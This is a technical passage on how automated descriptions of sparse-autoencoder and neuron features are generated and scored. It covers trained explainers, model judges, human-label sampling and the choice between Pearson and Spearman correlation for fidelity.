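Revision can also be expensive. Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with NLParam and HypoGeniC, two methods that refine descriptions over several rounds. On the congressional speeches, these cost $69.92 and $11.02 respectively, because a model has to label the training texts again for new descriptions. Across three datasets, they produced 24 and 20 significant descriptions out of 60, compared with 45 for HypotheSAEs. The methods differ in much more than revision, so the comparison is better evidence about cost than about whether revising improves a description. Any revised description also needs to be tested on pairs that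 were not used to revise it.

### Training a model to write descriptions

Choi and colleagues also trained an explainer to write good descriptions in fewer attempts. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 random neurons, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned the model to produce them. The trained explainer receives 10 to 20 excerpts with the strongest tokens marked and returns a short description, as before. The untrained model would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match the trained model's score with 50.

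They then trained a much smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the trained model's descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it did slightly better still. Describing every neuron in Llama, with 25 candidates for each side of its range, cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

An explainer trained in this way learns to write descriptions that score well. Choi and colleagues had also trained the scorer on similar descriptions, and they warn that it could pick up links between words and activations that make no sense to people. They therefore repeated the comparison with the human expert using a scorer without that training. The automated descriptions still scored higher than the expert's, at 0.38 against 0.34, but the evidence was weaker ($p = 0.02$).

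### Describing a feature from its direction

All of these explainers work from texts. SAEVerbalizer, which Meng and colleagues released in August 2026, works from the feature's direction (its column in the decoder). Their autoencoders take as input the numbers that Google's Gemma 3 language models compute for each token, so the direction is in the same space as those numbers. Meng and colleagues add the direction to the numbers and train the language model to name the concept.

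The prompt is the same for every feature and ends with "The target concept is:". At a chosen layer, Meng and colleagues change the model's list of numbers $h$ for each of the last four tokens of the prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of $h$ over those tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth of that average length. The layers up to this point stay frozen, so the direction keeps its meaning. Training adjusts the later layers until the model completes the sentence with the right description. The output has at most 15 tokens.

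The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, and another language model filtered out the poor ones. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the untrained version's descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's on 1.6% of unseen features that met the filter's standard. Training on 1,500 descriptions raised this to 36.4%, and training on 48,000 raised it to 52.3%. With a stricter filter, the final figure was 56.1%.

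A new description can agree with Neuronpedia's without accurately describing the feature. Meng and colleagues had a judge compare the two descriptions, and it could count them as agreeing if one was broader than the other or the two were closely associated. Meng and colleagues did not test whether the new descriptions predict activations. Where the descriptions disagree, the new one may sometimes be better. For one feature, Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", which was the most active word in every top example. Meng and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the new description is better.

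The trained model speeds up work on large autoencoders, such as the ones in this study with about 262,000 features, because it can describe each feature without a search for examples. An unlucky sample can't skew its descriptions, but it learned from descriptions that another model wrote from top examples, and it may have picked up the faults in those descriptions.

WIMHF would gain little from this because it has only 32 features per dataset. It also couldn't use the method as it stands, because its directions come from OpenAI's embedding model, not a language model that researchers can retrain. Meng and colleagues built adapters that carry directions from one language model to another, but they trained them on pairs of models that divide text into the same tokens, whereas an embedding is one list of numbers for the whole text.

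### How much a stronger explainer helps

In 2023 OpenAI reported that more capable explainers earned higher average scores, but that GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people. By October 2024 Choi and colleagues' explainer had outperformed their human expert. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and relied on training and repeated sampling, so using a stronger model is not the only way to raise scores.

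In Meng and colleagues' results, agreement rises steadily from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion one, which seems to show a large effect of size, but each model was describing its own features. With the adapters, the largest model could also describe the smaller models' features, which is a fairer comparison.

| Features taken from | Model writing the descriptions | Agreement, standard filter | Agreement, stricter filter |
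|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B, through an adapter | 18.2% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 37.6% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B, through an adapter | 32.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 52.3% | 56.1% |

The largest model did only slightly better than the smallest on the smallest model's features, and it did worse on the middle model's features. The adapters probably lose some information, which would hide part of the largest model's advantage. The smaller models' features may also be harder to describe. Either way, the explainer alone can't account for the rise from 17.6% to 52.3%.

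Comparing scores across papers is similarly doubtful. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in these scores. HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o and WIMHF used GPT-5, but they described different kinds of feature and used different scores, so comparing their results doesn't show what the newer model contributed.

Comparisons within one study are safer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a change to how autoencoders are trained, with Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B swapping the roles of explainer and judge. For five of eight language models, the change improved the scores of the most important features in both arrangements. This suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on which of the two is the explainer, but Qwen and Mistral are similar in size, so the swap doesn't test the effect of explainer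 strength.

A better explainer can raise the score only where the description limits it. Movva and colleagues point out that fidelity also depends on whether the feature has a describable meaning and on how reliable the judge is. In HypotheSAEs, they replaced the activations of 20 features with yes-or-no labels based on the descriptions and measured how much predictive power was lost. On the congressional speeches, none was lost, so a stronger explainer had no room to improve the predictions. On Yelp, $R^2$ fell by 0.06, which could be due to the descriptions, the judge's mistakes or the coarseness of yes-or-no labels.

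Meng and colleagues read the top examples of 200 random features from one layer of the language model Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern for 155 of them. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 and wrong for 22. By this rough estimate, a perfect explainer would have corrected only about one description in nine, mainly because most features had no clear pattern in their top examples to describe.

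## Labelling held-out pairs with the description

The judge tests a description by applying it to held-out pairs without access to the feature's activations. It labels a pair +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits response B better, and 0 if it fits neither.

Movva and colleagues collect 300 labels for each candidate description, more than ten times as many as earlier projects. Having this many labels averages out some of the judge's random mistakes, but not its consistent ones. The judge does far more work than the explainer, which is probably why it is a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort. Applying a phrase to two texts should also be easier than finding the phrase.

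### Blind labels in random order

If the judge were given the activation and it was positive, the judge could answer +1 without reading the description, so even a nonsensical description would score well. Because the activation is hidden, the judge has only the description to determine which of the many differences between A and B to look for, and in which direction.

The order of the responses could also reveal the correct label. In the explainer's five pairs, A is always the response with more of the feature. If the judge's pairs followed the same pattern, the correct label would always be +1, and a constant label can't correlate with anything. WIMHF prevents this by randomly swapping A and B.

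The swap also limits the harm from position bias, the tendency to favor a response because of where it appears. A judge that favors A will do so as often when the activation is negative as when it is positive, so the bias can't create a correlation where none exists, though it can weaken a real one. If every activation were +1 or −1, and a judge answered "A" on a tenth of the pairs regardless of content but got the rest right, a perfect correlation would fall to 0.90. Labelling each pair in both orders and averaging would raise it to 0.95 but require twice as many labels. Movva and colleagues don't mention doing this.

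### What "held out" covers

The explainer has not seen the held-out pairs, so a description that fits only a coincidence in the explainer's five examples should do badly on them. Community Alignment has four responses to each prompt, so a held-out pair can share a response with one of those examples, but this matters little when the explainer has seen only five pairs out of many thousands.

A more important limitation is that the held-out pairs come from the same dataset, so testing on them can't reveal an interpretability illusion. The winning candidate's reported score also comes from the same labels that WIMHF used to choose it.

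Another limit is that the judge sees only pairs on which the feature fires. The sustainability feature is zero on 87% of Community Alignment's pairs, and none of those enter its test. The test therefore measures whether "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options" picks out the right response when the feature is active, but not how often the phrase would also fit a response when the feature is zero. As a result, a description that is too broad can still pass.

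### How labels go wrong

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) object that description-based scores make it hard to separate how interpretable a feature is from how well the models wrote and tested its description.

Vague descriptions tend to get inconsistent labels and low scores. WIMHF kept one for Community Alignment, "emphasizes a broad, multifaceted approach without singling out any element", and two careful readers could easily disagree about which of two responses it fits better. Meng and colleagues used a model to filter their training descriptions, and told it to be wary of words like "things" and "terms" and of broad lists separated by commas. WIMHF has no such filter, but it drops features whose descriptions score low, so it probably loses some that a clearer description would have saved.

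Descriptions are vague partly because they are short, even when people write them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyzes labels that researchers wrote for 722 autoencoder features in two small language models. The labels average 2.98 words. Picking out one feature from 722 takes about 9.5 bits, and a label supplies about 6.65, which leaves as much uncertainty as choosing among about seven features. The researchers added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of those notes contain a hedge such as "mostly" or "sometimes". A judge given only the label would apply it without the hedge.

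Movva and colleagues ran what they call a basic "sniff test" of whether their descriptions were clear enough to apply. Three machine learning researchers from outside the project read 47 descriptions and considered whether they could easily decide if a response contained the concept. The median answer was yes for all 47. However, these descriptions were of features that predicted people's preferences, and the researchers gave their opinion without labelling any pairs.

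Negated descriptions are clear enough but easy to apply backwards. If only B discusses food, the correct label for "doesn't discuss food or cooking" is +1, because A fits the description. A judge that reacts to the word "food" will answer −1, which hurts the description's score more than a 0 would. When neither response mentions food, the description fits both equally, and a rule that reserves 0 for descriptions that fit neither response doesn't cover this case. In a separate test, which matched descriptions to annotators' reasons for their choices, Movva and colleagues told the judge to ignore direction, so "does not discuss AI" matched a comment praising the discussion of AI. The judge that measures fidelity can't ignore direction, because the sign of its label shows which response fits the description better.

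A similar gap appears when both responses show the concept. On LMArena, the feature for headings, lists and bold text fires on 45% of pairs, and in many of those both responses probably have some formatting. The judge then has to pick the one with more. If the amounts are close, it may choose almost at random or output 0. Because the test includes weak activations, many pairs will have differences that are hard to see.

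The most awkward error makes a description look better than it is. For example, "recommends lesser-known travel destinations" should get a 0 on a pair in which A lists obscure films and B lists blockbusters. But a capable judge might infer that the feature is probably about unusual choices in general and answer +1. That label matches the activation, so it raises the description's score, even though someone who later reads the description won't know that the feature also covers films.

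Telling the judge to apply the description literally would help, as would checking a sample of its labels by hand. Movva and colleagues print the explainer's prompt but not the judge's, so it isn't clear how literally the judge had to apply the description. It also isn't clear whether the judge's prompt included the user's message, which the judge would need for descriptions that refer to the user's instructions.

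### Agreement between model judges and people

Movva and colleagues don't compare their judge's labels with people's. The closest evidence comes from *C²R* (2026), a study of autoencoder training that also used GPT-5-mini as its judge. Three people repeated the work of the explainer and the judge for 30 features from the language model Gemma 2 2B, each making 450 predictions about whether a feature would fire. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their scores and the model's was only 0.74.

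These figures are compatible. Each person made only 15 predictions per feature, so one different answer can change a feature's score noticeably. A match rate can also be high because many of the cases are easy. The 0.74 is more informative for WIMHF, which uses scores to choose between candidates and to discard features. It suggests that GPT-5-mini is a good guide to the quality of a large set of descriptions and a rougher guide to any one of them. When the researchers repeated the scoring with GPT-5, its scores had a correlation above 0.81 with GPT-5-mini's for every training method, so even closely related judges don't give identical results.

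In two other studies, people checked model judges on texts written under steering, in which researchers strengthen a feature inside a language model and see how its output changes. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a judge described the effect of steering on each group of 12 texts and listed the texts that showed it. A person then read the description and the texts without seeing the list. The judge found 98% of the effects the person found, and the person confirmed 90% of those the judge reported. They agreed on 92% of texts, while two people agreed with each other on 93%.

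So the judge agreed with a person about as well as another person did, but its mistakes were more often cases where it marked the effect as present and the person didn't. We would expect such mistakes from a judge that interprets a description broadly. However, this judge was applying a description it had written itself, which may have made it more likely to find the effect, whereas WIMHF's judge applies a description that another model wrote.

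*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators. Three graduate students read descriptions of 100 features and chose which of three sets of texts matched each one. The test leaves out one student at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the other two about as well as that student does. The model passed against all three students ($p = 0.03$), with an allowance of 0.15 in its favor because a model is much cheaper than human annotators.

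This is encouraging, but none of the tasks exactly matched WIMHF's, which is to compare two responses to the same prompt. That may be easier than judging one text alone, because the judge doesn't need a fixed standard for what counts as "terse", but it may be harder when the responses differ only slightly.

### Human labels across the whole activation range

People are also an imperfect standard, and paying them is expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems for neurons in image-recognition networks. Crowdsourced studies typically show raters only the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues instead wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept across a whole dataset, including the images that barely activate the neuron. This requires someone to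 label every image, which costs about $600 per description for 50,000 images, so a study of a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

A random sample is cheaper but contains few useful images. The dataset was ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object, and a random sample of 180 images will usually contain none from a given class. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. A correlation is an average of products, one for each image, and the estimate varies least if the chance of drawing image $x_i$ is proportional to the size of its product:

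$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar{c}_i$ is the label for the concept, both standardized. An image with a large product is drawn often but counts for less each time. After that correction, every draw contributes an amount of the same size, so the estimate varies only because the signs differ.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the labels before the study. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated them with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, and mixed the result with ordinary random sampling:

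$$q(x) = 0.8\,q^{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

The second term, $p(x)$, gives every image the same chance of being drawn. Each sampled image gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, so an image that is ten times as likely to be drawn as another counts a tenth as much. SigLIP's predictions affect which images the raters see, but they don't bias the estimate. Mixing in $p(x)$ means that images SigLIP misses can still be drawn, and it keeps every weight at or below 5.

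This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The gain depended heavily on how well SigLIP recognized the concept. With 180 images, the average error fell from 68% of the true correlation to 9% for neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognized almost perfectly, but it was still 27% for those whose concepts it could hardly recognize. Sampling by activation alone, without SigLIP, did much better than random sampling but worse than the full method.

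The raters' mistakes needed a separate fix. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a description and 15 images at a time, and selected the images in which the concept was present. Their error rate was about 23%. Oikarinen and colleagues combined several ratings of an image with Bayes' rule, where $R$ is the set of ratings and $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$P(c{=}1 \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid c{=}1)\,P(c{=}1)}{P(R \mid c{=}1)\,P(c{=}1) + P(R \mid c{=}0)\,P(c{=}0)}$$

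Suppose 5% of images show a concept and each rater is wrong 23% of the time. If all three raters select an image, the probability that it shows the concept is 66%. If only two select it, the probability falls to 15%, because most images lack the concept, and it is more likely that two raters wrongly selected one of those than that one rater missed an image with the concept. A majority vote would treat both images as certain examples. The starting probability, 5% here, can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP.

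Modelling raters' errors instead of taking a majority vote is an established method. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, describe such models as better at recovering true labels and at estimating each annotator's accuracy. The simple model used here assumes one error rate for all raters. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried letting the rate vary by image, but the results were slightly worse, perhaps because even nine ratings per image were too few to estimate it.

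Combining ratings this way cut the number needed per image by a factor of about 3, and Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that both techniques together cut the ratings needed about 40-fold. They tested the techniques in a simulation and with real raters, who labelled 600 images for each of ten neurons, with nine ratings per image. They used ImageNet's own labels as the truth. In the simulation, better aggregation with random sampling needed 25 times as many ratings as both techniques together.

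The researchers had about $2.20 to spend on each description in the main study. They plotted the expected error for different ways of dividing this budget between images and raters, and chose 180 images with three raters each. The expected error was about 25% of the true correlation when every image had the same starting probability, and about 20% when SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities. An estimate of a true correlation of 0.20 would therefore typically be off by 0.04 or 0.05. That is too rough to rank two similar descriptions of one neuron, but good enough to compare methods over 100 neurons. The study covered 1,000 descriptions, from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two networks, and cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

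The table gives the average correlation for each method, with both kinds of starting probability.

| Description method | ResNet-50, SigLIP start | ResNet-50, equal start | ViT-B-16, SigLIP start | ViT-B-16, equal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
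| DnD | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |

Linear Explanations scored highest in every column. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, though here it could use only one, and it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD, which use language models to write free-form descriptions, did no better than methods that choose from a fixed list of concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the two methods' focus on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which makes the descriptions too specific, and to the descriptions' uneven quality. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters could not apply to an image.

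The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. The method used SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so a SigLIP starting probability may favor it. On ViT-B-16, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was 0.088 with the SigLIP starting probability and 0.008 without it, and the difference without it was not statistically significant on either network. In a separate test with no raters, Oikarinen and colleagues used the descriptions to find neurons that could classify images from three other datasets. Linear Explanations came first on all three, though by only 0.001 on one.

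Agreement also depended heavily on who the raters were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the paid raters was 0.40 in the check with ten neurons and between 0.19 and 0.27 in the main study. Three of the researchers labelled a sample for the same ten neurons, and their agreement was 0.77. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the raters rather than the concepts, although ambiguous descriptions probably made it worse in the main study.

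Without any human ratings, SigLIP had an error only about 15% higher than the full study design. It was about as accurate as 800 paid human ratings per neuron, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend relying on people alone only above about 1,000 ratings per neuron. This supports WIMHF's decision to use a model as the judge, at least where the alternative is a small number of hurried raters. WIMHF could also borrow the sampling method. If it included some pairs on which a feature is inactive and weighted them correctly, its 300 labels could test the description over the whole dataset.

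## Turning the labels into a correlation

When the judge has finished with a description, there are two lists of 300 numbers. One holds the feature's signed activations on the held-out pairs, and the other holds the judge's labels for the same pairs. The description's fidelity is the Pearson correlation between the two lists. Let $z_i$ be the activation on pair $i$, $\ell_i$ the label (+1, −1 or 0), and $\bar z$ and $\bar \ell$ the averages of the two lists. Written out in full, the definition that Movva and colleagues give is

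$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{300} (z_i - \bar z)(\ell_i - \bar \ell)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{300} (z_i - \bar z)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{300} (\ell_i - \bar \ell)^2}}$$

The numerator adds up one product per pair. The product is positive when the activation and the label are both above or both below their averages, and negative when one is above and the other below. Dividing by the spread of each list keeps the result between −1 and 1 and removes the units, so multiplying every activation by ten would not change the fidelity. If the judge's label is 0 for every pair, the labels have no spread and the correlation is undefined.

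Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one list that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. WIMHF's average fidelity of 0.33 therefore corresponds to about 11% of the variance in a feature's activations.

### Eight pairs by hand

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a small test. Here are made-up numbers for the sustainability feature on eight pairs:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
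|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Label | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Product | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 4 |

On pair 7, the feature is more active in response A, but the judge chose B. On pairs 3 and 6, where the activations are weak, the judge found the description fit neither response.

The activations add up to zero, so their average is zero and the top line of the formula is just the sum of the products, 14. The squared activations add up to 60. The labels average −0.25, and their squared distances from that average add up to 5.5. The correlation is

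$$r = \frac{14}{\sqrt{60 \times 5.5}} \approx 0.77$$

If the judge had labelled pair 7 correctly, the products would add up to 18, the labels would average zero, and their squares would add up to 6. The correlation would then be $18/\sqrt{60 \times 6}$, or about 0.95, so one mistake in eight lowers the correlation by 0.18.

Other changes to the labels have very different effects.

| Labels | Correlation |
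|---|---|
| Pair 7 correct, pairs 3 and 6 labelled 0 | 0.95 |
| As above, but pair 7 labelled 0 | 0.94 |
| As above, but pair 7 reversed | 0.77 |
| Pair 7 correct, but pair 1 reversed | 0.55 |
| Every pair given its correct direction, with no zeros | 0.91 |

Reversing a label lowers the correlation much more than replacing it with 0, especially when the activation is strong, because the activation multiplies the label. A judge that misreads a negated description as its opposite on a strong pair therefore does much more harm than one that answers 0 when unsure about a weak pair.

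In the last row, labelling pairs 3 and 6 as +1 and −1 lowers the score, even though these labels are more accurate than 0. Both pairs do have a direction, but their activations are only 1 and −1, while the other pairs labelled +1 or −1 have activations of 2 to 4 in magnitude. Giving the weak pairs the same labels as the strong ones makes the relationship between labels and activations less linear.

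### Why correct labels still score below 1

The labels record only which response has more of the property, while the activations also record how much more. So even if the judge gets every direction right, the correlation stays below 1 unless every activation has the same magnitude.

The size of the loss depends on the distribution of the activations. If each label is the sign of its activation, the product for a pair is $|z|$ and the square of each label is 1. If the feature is also symmetric, so that positive and negative activations are equally common and equally large, both averages are zero and the formula reduces to

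$$r = \frac{E|z|}{\sqrt{E[z^2]}}$$

where $E$ means the average over pairs. For the eight pairs above, $E|z|$ is 2.5 and $E[z^2]$ is 7.5, which gives the 0.91 in the last row. WIMHF's features should be roughly symmetric because the order of the responses in each pair is random.

If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, this ceiling for a judge that always picks a direction is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. If their magnitudes follow an exponential distribution, with many weak activations and a long tail of strong ones, the ceiling is about 0.71. A judge can exceed these figures by answering 0 on weak pairs. With Gaussian activations, answering 0 on the weakest 46% of pairs and giving the right direction on the rest would raise the correlation to 0.90, the most that labels of +1, 0 and −1 can achieve.

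WIMHF's features probably have higher ceilings than a full Gaussian would. The autoencoder sets small activations to zero, and the test leaves out pairs with an activation of zero, so few or none of the tested activations are close to zero. If the values before this cutoff were Gaussian and the cutoff kept the 12.5% with the largest magnitudes, the ceiling would be about 0.98. Real activations may have longer tails, which would lower the ceiling. Movva and colleagues don't report each feature's ceiling, though calculating it would require only the activations and no extra labels.

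The ceiling can't account for much of the gap between 1 and an average fidelity of 0.33. Suppose a judge always picks a side and makes its mistakes at random. A correlation of 0.33 then means that it picks the right response on 66% of pairs if all activations have the same magnitude and on 71% if they are Gaussian, compared with 50% for guessing.

The ceiling matters more when comparing scores across features. Descriptions of two different features can be equally good at picking the right response but get different scores because one feature's values have a longer tail. Candidate descriptions of the same feature share a ceiling, so it has little effect on which one WIMHF keeps.

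### How unreliable labels lower the score

A judge may label the same pair differently on different occasions, especially if the description is vague. In test theory, the reliability of a set of labels is the correlation between two independent attempts at producing them. If the errors are random and unrelated to the activations, unreliable labels shrink the correlation by the square root of their reliability:

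$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Here $r_{\text{stable}}$ is the correlation the description would get if the judge labelled every pair many times and the labels were averaged. The activations don't need this correction because the autoencoder gives the same value for a pair every time.

For example, suppose a judge that always picks a side reverses one label in ten at random. The labels from two separate runs would have a correlation of 0.64, and the reversals would multiply a description's score by the square root of that, 0.80. A description that would otherwise score 0.60 would score 0.48. With Gaussian activations, even a description that identified the right response on every pair would score only 0.64, because the ceiling also multiplies the score by 0.80.

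Movva and colleagues use 300 pairs partly to reduce the effect of a noisy judge. A larger sample makes the score steadier because the share of pairs the judge mislabels by chance varies less from one sample to the next. But random mistakes also lower the score, and they would lower it just as much with 3,000 pairs. To reduce that effect, the judge has to label each pair more than once. In the example, averaging two labels per pair would raise the reliability from 0.64 to 0.78 and the score from 0.48 to 0.53.

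Running the judge twice on even one sample of pairs would also measure its reliability. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of that reliability would then give an estimate of $r_{\text{stable}}$. This corrects only for inconsistent labels. If a judge interprets "doesn't discuss food or cooking" as its opposite every time, it is perfectly reliable, and averaging its labels doesn't remove the error.

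The formula probably overstates how much a real judge's mistakes lower the correlation, because it assumes that mistakes are equally likely on strong and weak pairs. Mistakes should be more common on weak pairs, where the responses differ less, and a mistake there lowers the correlation less. In the eight-pair example, reversing a label lowered the correlation by 0.18 when the activation was 2 and by 0.40 when it was 4.

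### When a few activations are very large

Because each activation multiplies its label, one huge activation can dominate the score. Suppose the activation on pair 1 were 40 instead of 4, with pair 7 labelled correctly. The Pearson correlation would fall from 0.95 to 0.57 even though the judge had made no new mistakes, because the labels don't reflect how much pair 1 differs from the rest. If the judge then reversed the label on pair 1, the correlation would be −0.19, even with the other seven labels unchanged.

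Spearman correlation avoids this by replacing the values in each list with their ranks before applying the same formula. Tied values each get the average of the ranks they cover, so all the +1 labels get one rank, all the zeros another and all the −1 labels a third. Since 4 was already the largest activation, raising it to 40 doesn't change its rank. The Spearman correlation is 0.94 with either value, and reversing the label on pair 1 lowers it to 0.51.

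de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, tested the two measures on simulated data and on psychological datasets. For normally distributed variables, the true values of the two never differ by more than 0.018, and Pearson varies less from sample to sample. For variables with heavy tails, Spearman varies less, and choosing it can cut the standard deviation of the estimate by about 20%. They recommend Pearson for light tails, and Spearman for heavy tails or data with outliers.

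By that advice, the right choice for WIMHF depends on how heavy-tailed its activations are, which Movva and colleagues don't report. There is also an argument for Pearson that applies regardless of the tails. A feature's meaning should be clearest where it fires strongly, so a description that fails on the strongest pairs is worse than one that fails on the weakest. Pearson gives the strong pairs more weight because it uses the activations themselves.

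Research on neurons seems to favor Pearson correlation. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron, using image and language models. They started with the correct concept for each neuron and corrupted its labels in two ways. The missing labels test removes a random half of the positive labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score after either change.

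The table shows how often the score fell by a noticeable amount. The last column comes from a separate experiment on how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing gives a score close to 0. "Top-and-random" means that half the tested inputs came from those that activated the neuron most strongly and half were random.

| Measure | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Ranking of correct descriptions |
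|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, all inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Spearman, all inputs | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80% | 60% | 0.34 |

Of all the measures, Pearson correlation over all inputs ranked descriptions best, and Spearman correlation over all inputs ranked them worst. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that most inputs neither activate a neuron nor contain its concept, and that these inputs largely determine the Spearman score. Because Spearman uses ranks, small differences among these inputs count as much as the differences that matter.

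That objection doesn't apply to WIMHF, because its test leaves out pairs on which the feature is inactive. Spearman could work well there. Reporting both measures would require no new labels, and a large difference between them would suggest that a few extreme pairs had largely determined the result.

### Pairs on which the feature is silent

The same table is less favorable to WIMHF's choice of pairs. With Pearson correlation, drawing half of the test inputs from the strongest activations made the score much worse at detecting descriptions that were too broad. WIMHF avoids that bias by sampling pairs at every activation strength above zero, but it leaves out pairs on which the feature is inactive. An average feature is inactive on seven pairs in eight, and the score doesn't fall when a description wrongly applies to those pairs.

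Suppose WIMHF had described the sustainability feature as "emphasizes ethical concerns". When the feature fires, the response that promotes sustainability is usually also the one that emphasizes ethical concerns, so the judge would choose the right response and the description would score well. But the description would also fit many responses about social justice or the treatment of workers, for which the feature may not fire.

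Randomly ordering the responses gives some protection against overly broad descriptions. In the study of neurons, a description such as "animal" gets a perfect score for a neuron that responds to pets if the test uses only images of pets. In WIMHF, a description that fits both responses equally well gives the judge no reason to prefer either, so its labels won't follow the activations. The random order doesn't protect against broad descriptions that fit the right response whenever the feature fires but also separate the responses in many other pairs.

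A worked example shows how much this can matter. Let a feature have an activation of +1 or −1 on 12.5% of pairs and zero on the rest, and let the judge's labels match it perfectly whenever it fires. Its correlation on the pairs that WIMHF tests is 1.00. Now suppose that the judge also gives a label of +1 or −1, at random, to 20% of the silent pairs. Over all pairs, the covariance and the variance of the activations are both 0.125. The variance of the labels is $0.125 + 0.875 \times 0.2 = 0.30$, so

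$$r = \frac{0.125}{\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.30}} \approx 0.65$$

The same reasoning gives a general rule. As long as the activations and labels both average about zero,

$$r_{\text{all pairs}} = r_{\text{firing pairs}} \times \sqrt{s}$$

where $s$ is the share of the judge's nonzero labels that fall on pairs where the feature fires. In the example, $s$ is 0.125 divided by 0.30, or 0.42. If the judge gave every silent pair a 0, $s$ would be 1 and including those pairs would make no difference.

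The effect is greater for rarer features. Among WIMHF's features for LMArena, the rarest (single-word answers) fires on 1% of pairs and the most common (formatting) on 45%. If both had perfect fidelity and the judge mislabelled 20% of silent pairs, the correlation over all pairs would be 0.90 for the formatting feature but only 0.22 for the single-word one.

Including silent pairs could also change which candidate is selected. A narrow description that applies to only half of the pairs on which a feature fires, and to no silent pairs, would score 0.71 whether or not silent pairs are included. A broad description that applies to every firing pair and 20% of silent pairs would score 1.00 on firing pairs alone but 0.65 on all pairs. WIMHF would keep the broad description, but scoring on all pairs would select the narrow one.

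Paulo and colleagues object to correlation scores that use only activating examples, and argue that a description should mainly identify when a feature fires. For the language-model features they studied, activating examples make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. A rule that predicted zero when a feature was inactive and its average strength when it fired could then account for most of the variance. The argument is weaker for WIMHF, whose features fire a thousand times as often, but the large majority of pairs still don't activate a given feature.

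### Reasons for testing only pairs on which the feature fires

The main advantage is that the judge has fewer pairs to label. A random sample of 300 pairs would contain about 38 on which an average feature fires, and only three for a feature that fires on 1% of pairs. To get 300 firing pairs by random sampling, the judge would have to label 2,400 pairs for the average feature and 30,000 for the rare one. At 2,400 pairs for each of 160 candidate descriptions, one dataset would need 384,000 labels instead of 48,000.

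Labelling errors also do more damage when the property is rare. Even a small error rate can ruin the correlation for a rare concept, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier account of the study that used importance sampling. They estimated that their paid raters were wrong 13% of the time on a few clear concepts. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, such raters would mark about 9 of those 10 but also about 129 of the other 990. A perfect description of a neuron that fired on exactly those 10 images would then get a correlation of only 0.21. Among firing pairs, where +1 and −1 are about equally common, reversing 13% of the labels would multiply the score by 0.74.

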